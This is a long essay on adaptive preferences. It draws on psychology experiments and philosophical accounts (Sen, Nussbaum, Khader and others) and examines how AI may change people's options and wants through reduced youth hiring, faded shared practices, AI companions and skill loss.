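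People also seem to put up with limits they don't notice. In *Response to restrictive policies*, Laurin, Kay and colleagues (2013) found that participants reacted favourably to a restrictive policy when nothing drew their attention to the restriction, and also when they knew about it but had too much else on their minds.

### Before and after a real change

Laurin then studied what happens when an expected change arrives. In three field studies, published as *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), she compared people's views just days before a change with their views just days after. *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes her method.

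Kristin Laurin surveyed San Francisco residents on the Tuesday before and the Tuesday after the city banned the sale of plastic water bottles. The second group viewed the ban more favourably. She then surveyed Americans twice before Donald Trump's inauguration and once in the three days after it. Their attitudes to the presidency improved once it had begun, even among people who had wanted another candidate and people who thought Trump had performed badly at the ceremony. Their attitudes seemed to improve because the presidency felt more real to them.

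Her study of smokers in Ontario is the closest to Ana's case. Shortly before the province banned smoking in parks and on restaurant patios, Laurin asked smokers how much of their smoking they did in such places. Those who answered again after the ban gave lower figures for their past smoking there than they had the first time, while those who answered again just before the ban did not change their figures. It seems that people made the loss feel smaller by remembering that they had smoked less in those places. Some may simply have been reluctant to admit to a habit that was now illegal, but the result is still a reason to be careful with Ana's sincere statement that she never much cared for translating.

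These studies have the advantage of measuring reactions to real laws and real presidents. Laurin couldn't randomly assign people to live under them, but she ran the surveys only days apart, which left little time for anything else to change people's minds. The short interval also means that she measured only first reactions. Later shifts seem to vary with the issue. In *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*, the Association for Psychological Science noted that support for abortion rights in the United States rose in the year after *Roe v. Wade*, while the Supreme Court's decision on same-sex marriage changed attitudes less.

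### Giving the fox a grape

In the fable, the fox tries and fails before he changes his mind. Sjåstad, Baumeister and Ent reproduced this in six experiments with 1,304 people in Norway and the United States, reported in *Greener grass or sour grapes?* (2020). In the usual procedure, which they described in Scientific American's *Does Failure Make Victory Seem Sweeter?*, participants took a practice version of a cognitive test and received an invented result that put half in the bottom 20% and half in the top 20%. They then predicted, on a scale from 0 to 10, how happy they would be to finish in the top 10% on the real test.

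People who believed they had failed expected less happiness from success, and in some experiments less pride and gratitude too. They also said the test had little to do with who they were or how their lives would go. The main exception was participants with a strong drive to achieve, who correctly predicted that a big improvement would delight them.

The researchers then gave everyone a top score. Those who had supposedly failed during practice were just as happy as the rest, and much happier than they had expected. This is the most direct evidence on whether the change reverses when the option comes back. It suggests that these participants had come to underestimate how good success would feel but could still enjoy it. That fits Breakey's suggestion that scorn can hide a desire that a person still has. If Ana is like these participants, she would enjoy translating a novel more than she expects.

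But people can enjoy something without wanting it again. A fox who has decided never to jump again could still enjoy a grape that fell at his feet. The researchers gave participants the top scores, so they didn't find out whether anyone would have worked for one or given up anything to get it. The participants had also believed they were failures for only a short time, whereas Ana has had years to get used to her failure.

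Failure doesn't always produce sour grapes. In *How Current Failures Affect Evaluations of Future Goals*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) gave 350 people a quiz described as fun, in which they guessed things like the weight of a whale or the number of leaves in a picture. People who supposedly did well on one half and badly on the other expected more happiness from a future high score on the half they had done badly on. In a second study with 407 people, failure lowered the value of success when the test threatened participants' view of themselves. When it didn't, there was some evidence that failure raised the value of success.

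If Wang and colleagues are right, people devalue a goal to protect their self-esteem, and not simply because they can't reach it, whereas frustration alone was enough for Elster's fox. Ana could have put the end of her commissions down to prices or taken it as a judgement on her work. From these experiments, we would expect her to turn against translating only if she took it as a judgement.

### Posters, careers and values

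Almost all of these experiments took place within an hour or a few weeks. Sharot and colleagues did return to their participants after three years to see whether choosing had a lasting effect on what they liked. Izuma and Murayama were not convinced that it did, because the control choices were made three years after the others and may therefore have been more or less erratic than the earlier ones. Sharot and colleagues had also reported a significant difference from the control condition only for the first session. Studies of people who have become disabled cover years of real loss, but those losses were not randomly assigned.

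A useful and easy extension of Laurin's studies would be to question smokers again after a government repeals a ban, as sometimes happens. If smokers who had played down their time on patios remembered more of it once they could smoke there again, their earlier playing down would look like an adjustment to the law. If they didn't, they might have learned that they could do without smoking there. This is Elster's test of sending the labourer back to the farm, which Sjåstad and colleagues ran only in a brief form when they gave participants top scores.

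The stakes were also low, in the free-choice experiments by design. Researchers choose items that people like about equally, such as their seventh and ninth favourite prints, so that they can detect a small effect. According to *Constructive Alignment*, choosing changes preferences most often when they were weak or uncertain to begin with. That would make a professional translator's preferences hard to change. But in Laurin's speed-limit experiment, the people who drove most changed most, which suggests that having more to lose can also produce more adaptation. An experiment to decide between these possibilities would require taking away people's careers at random, so nobody can run it.

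People may keep their aims even after real losses. *The Surprising Benefits of Giving Up*, an article in Nautilus, describes a review of 235 studies of how people adjust their goals when they meet obstacles. According to the review, letting go of a hard-to-reach goal is often good for people. But someone can stop pursuing a goal and still wish she could have reached it.

The experimenters mostly measured ratings of prints, of laws, and of how happy a test score would make someone. *Constructive Alignment* separates preferences into layers, from passing wants at the surface, through practical goals and a person's sense of who she is, to abstract values. An opinion of a print belongs near the surface. A driver can decide that phoning at the wheel doesn't matter to her without changing her views on freedom and safety. Ana's values would have changed only if she had come to think differently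 about what makes work worth doing.

Her ranking of the two jobs has also reversed. A shift of 0.40 standard deviations can easily reverse the ranking of two prints that someone likes almost equally, but it would take a much larger shift to make a committed translator prefer checking. Small shifts might add up to a large one over years of taking the available work and finding reasons to like it. These experiments mostly measured responses to a single choice, law or failure, so we can't tell from them whether that happens.

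## When an adapted preference counts as corrupted

The smokers and students in these experiments knew what they stood to lose, but people who have been poor all their lives may not. Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, described someone who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made satisfied with his lot. Sen thought we obviously could not conclude that this person was doing well just because he was happy, and he used the case to argue against economists who judge how well people live by how satisfied they are.

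Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, explained how deprived people could become content with their situation without any propaganda. They may be used to inequality, unaware that society could change, or without hope. It makes sense for someone in that position to take pleasure in small mercies and to want only what seems feasible, because this saves her from constant disappointment. Her deprivation then hardly shows in a measure of happiness or fulfilled desire, although she is still underfed.

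The philosopher Martha Nussbaum gave real examples in *Women and Human Development* (2000). Jayamma carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for many years. The women there did heavier work than the men for less money and had no chance of promotion, but Jayamma didn't protest or seem to think things could be different. Vasanti stayed for years with a husband who beat her. She thought the beatings were bad but part of a woman's lot.

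Sen supported his argument with figures on survival, which don't depend on what anyone says about herself. In the 1980s there were about 106 women for every 100 men in Europe and North America, but 97 in the less developed countries. He calculated that India would have had about 30 million more women if its ratio had matched Africa's. Yet observers had often remarked that a typical rural Indian woman, asked about her own welfare, would either not understand the question or answer by describing how her family was doing. Some scholars concluded that the idea of personal welfare didn't apply there. Sen replied that hunger and illness harm a woman whether or not she thinks about her own welfare, and that not thinking about it is the kind of attitude that helps such inequalities last.

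He used bargaining theory to explain how. In the mathematician John Nash's solution, two people choose the division that maximises the product of their gains, compared with what each would have if they failed to agree. Suppose a husband and wife can share 100 units of income, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. If each cares only about their own share, the product is largest when they split the income equally. But suppose she values a unit for him at a quarter of a unit for herself, while he still values only his own. The product is then largest when she gets about 33 units and he gets about 67.

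The arithmetic is the same whether she is generous or has learned to think her own share matters less. Sen added that the winner of one round tends to enter the next in a stronger position, with better education, skills and outside work. An adapted preference can therefore shrink the options that produced it. If Ana says she never much cared for translating, she won't press publishers for better terms, and they'll have even less reason to offer them.

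### Reports of illness

Sen's best-known evidence comes from a health survey at Singur, in Bengal, in 1944, the year after a great famine. Widows there reported far less ill health than widowers, although widows were among the most deprived people in rural India. Sen later made a similar comparison between states. Kerala had the highest literacy and longevity in India, and its people reported the most illness. In Bihar, where schools and clinics were poor and lives were short, people reported very little illness. Americans reported the same illnesses at even higher rates than Keralans. *Morbidity in India since 1944* (Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap, 2017) quotes Sen's explanation that people with schooling and medical care are better at recognising illnesses that others take for a natural state of the body.

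If Sen is right, less educated people should report less illness than their more educated neighbours. But in a 2014 national survey, Srinivasan and colleagues found that people of lower social and economic status reported more. They also review an earlier analysis by Subramanian and colleagues, which found that the odds of reporting illness were about 1.5 times as high for people with no formal education. A study within Kerala fits Sen's view better, because people in the highest-spending households were 41% more likely to report an illness than those in the lowest-spending.

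More reported illness among the poor doesn't refute Sen, because the poor are probably ill more often. If they fall ill three times as often as the rich but report only twice as much illness, a third of their illness is missing from the survey. To find out whether the poor underreport illness, doctors would have to examine the respondents. Srinivasan and colleagues note that nobody has yet established how self-reports relate to medical examinations.

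These reports also concern beliefs more than preferences. A man who thinks a constant cough is normal may want to be healthy as much as anyone. Sen himself warned against treating happiness as a guide to values, and thought a person could learn to be happy without something she still values. Wanting something and valuing it can also occur separately. Sen thought that valuing something is a good reason to want it, but that "because I want it" is a strange explanation for valuing it.

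So Ana could be fully content with checking and still think translating is the finer work. Then only her mood would have adapted. She could also be resigned, which Breakey distinguishes from a change in preference. People who learn from experience that nothing they do will help may still want something but stop acting on it. To an observer, they look much like people who have lost interest.

### Never having wanted it

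The fox wanted the grapes before he despised them, but someone who adapts from birth may never have had the earlier desire. Suppose Ana's niece is ten when the translation commissions disappear. She loves languages, and when she finishes school she takes a job checking machine translations, because that is what people who love languages now do. It never occurs to her to translate a novel herself.

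The tests that compare a person with her earlier self don't help here. The niece has never ranked translating above checking, so no preference of hers has reversed, and she has no former life to return to. Another test, proposed by Colburn, is whether she could accept the explanation for her preference and still keep it. But if someone told her that she never wanted to translate because nobody around her did it for a living, she would probably accept this and keep her preference, as most people would if they learned why they had never wanted to be falconers.

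Limits shape everyone's wants to some extent, and some of those limits are good for us. Breakey borrows Nussbaum's example of children who wish they could fly and later accept that they can't. Their preference has adapted, and they are better off for it. To say that Jayamma's case is different, we need a standard based on more than whether her preference fits her options.

### Autonomy without a view of the good

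Procedural accounts of autonomy consider only how people form or keep their preferences. On a typical version, a preference is autonomous if the person can reflect critically on it and on how she acquired it, and still accept it as her own. This approach is attractive because nobody has to tell her what a good life is. Ana passes if she can look honestly at the end of her commissions and still stand by her preference for checking. Her niece would probably pass easily.

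The philosopher Natalie Stoljar argued in *Autonomy and the Feminist Intuition* (2000) that such tests are too easy to pass. She discussed the sociologist Kristin Luker's interviews with women who had risked pregnancy by not using contraception. Luker found that they had weighed the advantages and disadvantages of using it, so many would satisfy a procedural test. One disadvantage was that using contraception meant admitting that they planned to have sex, which they had learned to think improper for women. Stoljar held that they were still not autonomous, because an oppressive norm had determined what counted as a disadvantage.

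Friedman's obedient wife presents the same difficulty. In Ana's case, the difficulty would come from a belief, common among her new colleagues, that fussing over a sentence is self-indulgent. Even if she reflected with great care, this belief would still decide the outcome. But if the belief were true, it would be a good reason to prefer checking. Objecting to it requires judging that it is mistaken about the value of work, and a procedural account was supposed to avoid such judgements.

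### Nussbaum's list

In *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, Nussbaum accepts the need for such judgements. Sen proposed comparing people's lives by their capabilities, meaning what they are able to do or be, such as being well nourished or appearing in public without shame. Nussbaum argues that this approach can support a theory of justice only if someone specifies which capabilities matter most. Her list of ten includes bodily health, bodily integrity, affiliation, play, and practical reason, which is the ability to form a view of the good and plan one's life.

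The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns, in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, explains how Nussbaum uses her list of central capabilities to identify adaptive preferences. A preference is adaptive when someone doesn't want something on the list because injustice, oppression, ignorance or unreflective habit has deformed what they want. On this account, Vasanti's acceptance of her beatings doesn't excuse them, whether or not she ever expected anything better, because bodily integrity is on the list.

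Nussbaum's list also includes using imagination and thought to produce works of one's own choice, such as literary works. But she asks only that people have each capability up to some threshold, and leaves them free not to use it. Ana can still translate poems in the evening, though she has lost the chance to earn a living from it. She would probably be above the threshold, unless checking paid so badly that she had to work evenings too.

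The usual objection is that a philosopher has no authority to decide what everyone should be able to do. Sen preferred to leave the selection to public discussion. But according to LibreTexts, a group with low aspirations may leave a capability off its list because its members think they could never have it. People like Jayamma might not vote to include equal pay. I know of no procedure for choosing a list that rules out both distortion by adaptation and the imposition of an author's own values.

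### Khader's three conditions

Serene Khader, a philosopher who works on development and feminism, wanted a standard that would apply to fewer people. In her 2011 book, as quoted by LibreTexts, she calls a preference inappropriately adaptive if it meets three criteria. It must be inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing, the person must have formed it in conditions that were bad for their basic flourishing, and we must think that they wouldn't have formed it in better conditions.

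Each condition excludes some people whom a simpler test would include. Amy, who loves tennis because her parents forced her to play, does not meet the first because playing does not harm her. A wealthy man who ruins his health for a bet does not meet the second. A nun who fasts in a poor village but would fast just as strictly in a rich one does not meet the third. Khader deliberately kept the idea of basic flourishing vague because people from different cultures agree more about the basics than about the details.

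None of the conditions requires an earlier desire, so the definition covers people who have been deprived since birth. But it doesn't cover Ana or her niece, because a person can flourish, at least in the basic sense, while checking machine output, even if the work is dull. Anyone who thinks Ana's values have become corrupted therefore needs either a more demanding view of the good than Khader's or an objection to how her preference came about.

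The third condition is the hardest to apply, because observers must guess what someone would have wanted in a different life. Khader warned that outsiders may blame a woman's psychology when she really lacks options, miss a trade-off in which she gives up one good thing for another, or fail to recognise that people in another culture or class are flourishing. She therefore recommended that development workers who suspect an adaptive preference first discuss with the people concerned how it affects their lives, and then look for a remedy with them.

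### Blaming the options

Even a careful diagnosis can be insulting, because it can seem to imply that a woman can't think for herself or that what she cares about is worthless. Rosa Terlazzo tried to avoid this in *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully* (2016) by setting requirements for the circumstances in which people form their preferences, rather than directly for what they prefer. A critic can then object that Jayamma had too few decent options when she came to accept her job, without saying that she was foolish to accept it.

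By this standard, Ana's case depends on what else was open to her when she began to prefer checking. If she could have taught, edited or retrained without much hardship, nothing is wrong with her preference. If the alternative was to lose her flat, something was wrong with her circumstances, however content she is now. This standard is closer than the others to what bothers people about her case, because her options changed first.

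A test that looks only at whether people had adequate options may count too many preferences as adaptive, though. Suppose the fasting nun's village offered women only marriage or the convent. Her options were plainly inadequate, but she had a vocation and would have chosen the convent anywhere. Her preference would still count as adaptive unless we also required that the lack of options caused it. We also have to decide which options are decent and how many of them a person should have, and that takes a theory of the good too. But this theory is about what people should be able to choose, and they can disagree with it in their own lives without being at fault.

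### Making the best of a bad job

In *Adaptive Preference* (2007), the philosopher H. E. Baber argued that most of the famous cases involve no change of preference. On her view, most of these people are like the fox that eats fallen apples but still wants the grapes. Jayamma may put up with low pay because the alternative is no pay, and she would presumably take a man's wages if the kiln offered them. Vasanti may have stayed because she had nowhere else to go.

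If Baber is right, these women aren't getting what they want most, so a utilitarian who aims to satisfy people's preferences has a reason to improve their options. He needs no theory of the good, and nobody has to correct the women's values. But Baber's account doesn't fit people who would turn down the better option. It would fit Ana only if she secretly still preferred translating, and she says sincerely that she doesn't.

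It is hard to tell how common each situation is. LibreTexts describes Tania Burchardt's analysis of a survey that followed people born in Britain in 1970. Among sixteen-year-olds who could have stayed in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced who did. Burchardt concluded that even people with the same opportunities choose differently if they have adapted to having less. But a poor sixteen-year-old might also leave school because her family needs her wages, which is the sort of trade-off Baber had in mind. David Clark reviewed the evidence from development studies and found only limited support for the claim that deprived people adapt.

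Donald Bruckner, who doubted that covert influences matter, went further than Baber and defended preferences that really have adapted. According to Breakey, Bruckner held that an adaptive preference is rational, however it arose, if the person would endorse it on reflection. Because past choices and circumstances shape most of what people want, Bruckner argued that we should presume adaptive preferences are rational unless there is some reason to think otherwise.

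Breakey added reasons to welcome some of these changes. Someone who wants what she can't have is anxious before she fails and disappointed afterwards. The wanting may itself be unpleasant, and it takes time and effort from things she could achieve. Breakey calls the sensible response Hellenistic adaptation, after the Stoics and Epicureans, who thought it unwise to keep desires that are unlikely to be fulfilled. A person who adapts this way stops wanting the thing but doesn't persuade herself that it was worthless. Ana would be an example if she said, "It was wonderful work, and I no longer want it." She says instead that she never much cared for it, which is closer to the fox's response to the grapes.

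Bruckner admitted that his test depends on what counts as reflection. If brief thought is enough, a person might endorse an inconsistent set of preferences, but requiring her to know everything relevant about every alternative would be too much. The wife in Friedman's example would endorse her obedience under most versions of the test. Bruckner could reply that this only shows that her preference is rational, and that the injustice lies in how her husband and her society treat her. I think this is right about how others should behave towards her. It is less helpful to someone who has to decide how much of the housework she should do, because asking her will only produce the answer her upbringing gave her.

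Breakey also suggested that limits to adaptation could show what people need. When people can't adapt and instead become helpless and resigned, they may lack something everyone needs, such as some control over their lives. Nussbaum could then use evidence of these limits to defend her list. But this test would miss some needs if Sen is right that people can be ill and underfed and still take pleasure in their lives, because they need food even if they have adapted to having too little.

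In *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2017), Dale Dorsey drew the most radical conclusion, that a preference doesn't count for less merely because it is adaptive. If we should give little weight to Jayamma's acceptance of low pay, the reason must be some other defect, such as ignorance of what she could have had or a conflict with what she values. The same defect would discredit a preference that had nothing to do with her options, so we don't need the concept of adaptation to explain what is wrong with hers.

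The standards above mostly support Dorsey on this point. Nussbaum, Khader and Terlazzo each add a claim about the good or about justice, and their verdicts depend mostly on that claim. But a preference's history can still be useful evidence. Learning that Ana turned against translating in the month her commissions stopped doesn't prove that her judgement is wrong, but it gives her friend a reason to ask whether she has forgotten what she liked about it. He wouldn't have that reason if she had given it up at the height of her success.

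### Disability

Many people with serious disabilities say their lives go well, which often surprises people without disabilities. They may have adapted as Sen's deprived groups have, in which case a health service that relied on what they say would do too little for them. But they may simply know more about their lives than other people do, and then treating their satisfaction as a symptom would insult them and ignore the best evidence available.

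The standards conflict in the case of someone who has been blind from birth and doesn't want to see. She can reflect on her preference and endorse it, so she passes Bruckner's test and most procedural ones. Nussbaum's list includes being able to use the senses, which suggests that this person lacks something important whether or not she minds. On Khader's definition, the answer depends on whether blindness is inconsistent with basic flourishing, which is what the two sides disagree about.

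Elizabeth Barnes argued in *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009) that one can't dismiss what disabled people say by calling their preferences adaptive, because the diagnosis assumes that disability is bad for them. For comparison, a woman may be glad to be a woman in a society where men have easier lives, and she has had to live with her situation just as a blind person has. Few people would explain her gladness as sour grapes, because they don't think being a woman is a misfortune in itself. Those who explain a blind person's contentment that way are assuming that blindness is a misfortune in itself.

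Some evidence comes from people who have lived both with and without a condition. A colostomy is an opening in the abdomen through which waste leaves the body, and surgeons can sometimes reverse it. Smith, Sherriff and colleagues found in *Misremembering Colostomies?* (2006) that former patients rated life with a colostomy lower than current patients did. Both groups had experienced it, so ignorance does not obviously explain the difference. The current patients may have adapted to their condition and now rate it too highly. But the former patients may have adapted to living without a colostomy, or may mainly remember the illness that led to the operation.

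This is the test of sending the labourer back to the farm, and it shows one of the test's limits. Reversing people's circumstances can show that a judgement depends on them, but not which circumstances lead to better judgement. People without disabilities have also adapted to their bodies, and when they imagine being blind they may think mostly of the first weeks. Someone blind from birth doesn't even have an earlier judgement, made while sighted, to compare with their present one.

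Many practical decisions don't depend on settling this. A city can build ramps without deciding whether wheelchair users are mistaken to be content, since ramps give them more options either way. Decisions that require a comparison are harder. If a health service must choose between paying for a cure and paying for better support, someone has to decide how bad the condition is, and patients, former patients and the public may each give a different answer.

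### Values that fit the world

Nora Ammann, a researcher on AI alignment, approached the same problem by asking when a change in values is legitimate. She argued that human values can change in legitimate or illegitimate ways and that AI systems can increasingly influence them, so designers should avoid systems that cause illegitimate changes or prevent legitimate ones. Her main test is how far people determine the changes in their own values. Someone who takes up music because she hopes to learn to appreciate it mostly directs how her tastes develop, even though she can't yet know what she will come to value.

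Ammann also described the problem in terms of direction of fit, an idea from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. On the traditional view, we should change our beliefs to fit the world, but we try to make the world fit our values. If values can properly change with experience, though, the world must sometimes be allowed to change them, and we need to know when. Ana's assistant chooses jobs to fit her preferences. If she is like the fox, her preferences had already changed to fit the jobs available, so the assistant is choosing jobs based on preferences that the job market shaped.

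One of Ammann's readers objected that a person's fundamental values should never change, and that what she calls value change is only a change of means. On this view, Ana's love of translating might have been a means to something more basic, such as work that leaves room for judgement. If checking leaves as much room for judgement, she has lost nothing that matters. But as the same reader admitted, people rarely sort their values into means and ends. A frustrated person might well decide that whatever she had lost was only a means.

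Ana's change was partly self-determined. She chose every checking job herself and nobody deceived her. But if losing the commissions changed her mind without her noticing, she didn't direct the most important part of the change. Ammann treats self-determination as a matter of degree, which seems realistic, but she gives no threshold below which a change becomes illegitimate.

The test is more useful for Ana's niece, because it also applies to changes that don't happen. Ammann worried that systems which serve a fixed description of what people value will narrow what those people notice, giving them fewer chances to discover other things worth caring about. An assistant that relies only on what the niece already likes may never show her a novel in need of a translator. Her values would then stay the same, and on Ammann's account that could still be a wrong to her.

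The standards differ in what an investigator would have to know in order to apply them:

| Standard | Needs the preference's history? | Needs a theory of the good? | Needs a persuader? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural autonomy | Usually | No | No |
| Central capabilities | Yes, to show what deformed the preference | Yes, a list | No |
| Khader's three conditions | Yes | Yes, of basic flourishing | No |
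| Terlazzo's account | Yes, the options at the time | Yes, of adequate options | No |
| Bruckner's endorsement | No | No | No |
| Ammann's self-determination | Yes | No | No |

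## How AI changes people's options without addressing them

None of these standards requires a persuader, so a preference could count as corrupted just because someone's options had changed. Technology often changes options for reasons that have nothing to do with the people affected. *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (Danaher and Sætra, 2023) describes six ways technology can alter what people consider good or right: by changing their options, how easy those options are to act on, which relationships they can have, what they expect of one another, who has power over whom, and how they see a situation.

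Contraception is their example of an option becoming less risky. They cite estimates that the yearly risk of unwanted pregnancy from sex is more than 85% without contraception and below 5% with effective contraception. Attitudes to sex before marriage then relaxed. Plenty of people argued about it, but the lower risk gave even those who never heard the arguments a reason to change their minds. The stigma of having a child outside marriage also weakened. The economist Marina Adshade attributes this partly to pregnancies among couples who took advantage of the new norm and whose contraceptives failed, or who hadn't used any.

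Danaher and Sætra left open how people's beliefs will change and whether the new ones will be better. When something valuable becomes harder to get, they thought, people may settle for an easier substitute or may prize it more. If the truth is hard to find online, some people will look for reassurance instead, and others will admire anyone who takes the trouble to find it. The first group resembles the fox in the sour grapes fable, while the second is closer to the participants in Brehm's experiment who wanted a record more once they couldn't have it.

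To show that AI has caused adaptive preferences, a researcher would need evidence both that it removed an option and that people stopped wanting that option. The largest recent datasets come from payrolls and hiring records, so they cover people's options but not what people want.

### Work that no longer pays

If AI can do a task cheaply, a firm may hire fewer people to do it. Someone who hoped for that career then can't start it, and in time she may stop wanting it. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) examined the hiring step using records from ADP, a payroll company for American employers. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. They ranked occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning roughly how far a language model could do their tasks.

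Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the rest. Relative to November 2022, their employment was therefore 19% lower in the exposed occupations than in the others. A year earlier, the gap was 15%. Employers produced it mostly by hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more.

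Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%. Young workers' employment fell mainly in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, and held steady or rose where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

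The researchers do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Exposed and less exposed occupations had also diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and remote work doesn't explain it.

Similarly, *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, Banque de France, October 2026) found that since late 2022 permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations where AI can easily do or assist with the tasks. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* put the drop at 75,000 permanent contracts a year among people aged 21 to 29. Fewer contracts also ended, and firms that used AI intensively did not employ significantly more or fewer people than other firms.

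Statistics Canada was more sceptical, as MoneySense reported in *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that the decline had another cause. In the American data, young people's employment in the less exposed jobs rose, so the two countries may really differ. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury, concludes that studies can't yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because it is too early and firms' adoption is still modest.

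If AI caused even part of these falls, most of the people who lost an option never had the job. They are more like Ana's niece than Ana, who as a freelancer would not appear in payroll data. Nobody tells a young person that a firm would have hired her five years ago, and she may notice only that her friends are applying for other things.

None of these researchers set out to measure what young people want. Expectations may matter as much as vacancies. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and individuals stop developing a skill because they expect AI to take over the work, which makes AI more likely to do so. The French Treasury cites a 2025 survey in which 62% of people in France thought AI put jobs at risk, so many students could be adapting to losses that haven't happened yet. But a student who switches from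 translation to nursing may only be prudent, and could still wish that translation paid.

Many students may well go on wanting to enter a shrinking profession, since it doesn't definitely exclude anyone and participants in Laurin's experiments resisted restrictions that were only likely. Falling applications would not show whether students had stopped wanting the career. Researchers would need to ask students whether they would choose it over another career if both paid the same and had plenty of vacancies, and to keep asking as the vacancies disappeared.

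### Practices that other people leave

Suppose twelve people meet every week to practise Spanish, and they need at least eight members to cover the room's rent. Five find an AI tutor more convenient and stop coming. The other seven can't afford the room, so the group closes. Those seven lose the group without having used the tutor, and nobody has told them that meeting in person was a waste of time. The five who left may not have wanted the group to close either. If one of the seven says a year later that the evenings were rather dull, she may be right, but she may also think less of them because she can no longer go.

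Kulveit and colleagues expect this to happen on a large scale. As more conversation and entertainment pass through AI systems, people who don't use them will find it harder to take part in culture and to keep up with others. They suggest that some parts of culture may eventually be accessible only through AI, much as people now need lawyers to deal with the legal system. They argue for this but have not measured how many practices have faded or how people felt afterwards.

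Mobile phones are a useful precedent. As Danaher and Sætra point out, people with only a landline were out of reach whenever they left the house, and nobody expected them to apologise for it. Now people have to explain themselves if they don't answer. But many did not come to like this. Some add a line to their emails saying they don't expect a reply outside office hours, and some countries have made it illegal for managers to demand one. People who had fully adapted to being always available would hardly have wanted such laws.

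### Companions

Human friends are busy and sometimes impatient, but Kulveit and colleagues note that AI can offer almost unlimited affection and understanding. They point to the rise of AI romantic partners and to people who describe AI models as close friends. These companions may also reduce the options of people who don't use them. If a woman's friends spend their evenings with AI companions, she has fewer people to see. She might come to care less about company, or become lonelier and want it more.

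The popularity of AI companions doesn't show whether they weaken people's wish for human contact, because many users may have been short of company to begin with. For them, a companion adds an option. A trial would have to assign companions at random and measure how much people wish for human contact separately from how much time they spend with others, since someone may see her friends less and still miss them. Even then, a change in a user's wishes could come from what the companion said to her. A cleaner test would look at the users' friends, whose options shrink although no AI has spoken to them.

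Danaher and Sætra disagree about whether a person who is content with an AI companion has lost anything. Danaher has argued that relationships with machines can have the same kind of value as relationships with people. Sætra thinks love for a robot would be deficient because it would rest on power, convenience and control, whereas human love involves mutuality and respect. If Sætra is right, a trial that found no loneliness among users could still have missed a loss, just as Sen thought a happiness survey could miss hunger.

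### Skills lost through disuse

Someone who lets AI do a task may get so little practice that she can no longer do it well herself. She then loses the option of doing it unaided, although nobody has forbidden it. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that this happens. The most direct comes from Budzyń and colleagues (2025), who studied doctors performing colonoscopies at several centres. After several months of routinely using AI, the doctors detected adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) in a smaller share of the procedures they did without it.

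Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) had people write essays, some with the help of a language model. Those who used the model remembered less of their own writing and still did worse when they later wrote unaided. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) found that people who had relied more on satellite navigation had poorer spatial memory when they had to find their own way. When some of them were retested three years later, the results were consistent with this finding.

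Margondai and colleagues admit that this evidence is mixed. Some of it is correlational, and a bad sense of direction may lead people to use navigation more. The colonoscopy study was observational, so something besides AI could have changed at those centres. Even so, the studies together make it plausible that people lose skills they stop using. As Margondai and colleagues describe them, the studies measured how well people performed, not how much they valued the skill. A doctor who now finds fewer adenomas without AI may care about that ability as much as before.

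Margondai and colleagues propose one way a person's values could change along with her options. In what they call preference inversion, she experiences her dependence on AI as something she prefers. This occurs only when she prefers to keep delegating, can no longer do the task unaided to a set standard, and discounts or denies the loss. If she still has the skill, or sees clearly what she has given up, they count her preference as sensible delegation. This is a hypothesis, and they say the central parts of their model still need testing.

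The fox also denies his loss, so the idea fits well with Elster's. But it is hard to tell whether someone is discounting a loss or has correctly judged it to be small. Many adults prefer a calculator, would struggle with long division, and don't mind. They appear to meet all three conditions, yet few people think their values are corrupted. To treat them differently from the doctors, we need a view about which abilities are worth keeping.

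Margondai and colleagues discuss the old objection that people had similar fears about earlier tools. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warned that writing would make people forgetful, and others have since worried about printing, calculators and search engines. Margondai and colleagues answer that AI can replace judgement, that companies often design it to keep people using it, and that it can adapt to each user as they practise less. These are reasons to expect a larger loss of skill than calculators caused. Whether people will stop caring about the skill is a separate question.

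Margondai and colleagues expect people's unaided performance to hold up for a while as they delegate more to AI, then drop sharply past a threshold. If skills merely fade, the decline should be gradual. Researchers could test this by following similar people with and without AI for a long time and occasionally taking the AI away. They would have to analyze each person separately, because averaging can hide sharp drops. If one person's ability collapses after 100 hours of delegation, another's after 200 and a third's after 300, the group's average will decline fairly smoothly even though each person's ability fell suddenly.

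Researchers could use the same study to look for preference inversion by also asking participants how much they would like to do the task themselves. They could then retrain those who had lost interest, since relearning a skill is usually much quicker than learning it the first time. If the interest came back with the skill, the earlier indifference was probably an adaptation to being unable to do the task.

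### Options that nobody sees

A person can also lose an option in practice because she no longer notices it. Danaher and Sætra borrow the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's comparison of options to doors. A person's freedom depends on how many doors there are and how easily she can see and open them. An AI assistant that chooses a restaurant or suggests a reply leaves the other options available but makes her less likely to look for them.

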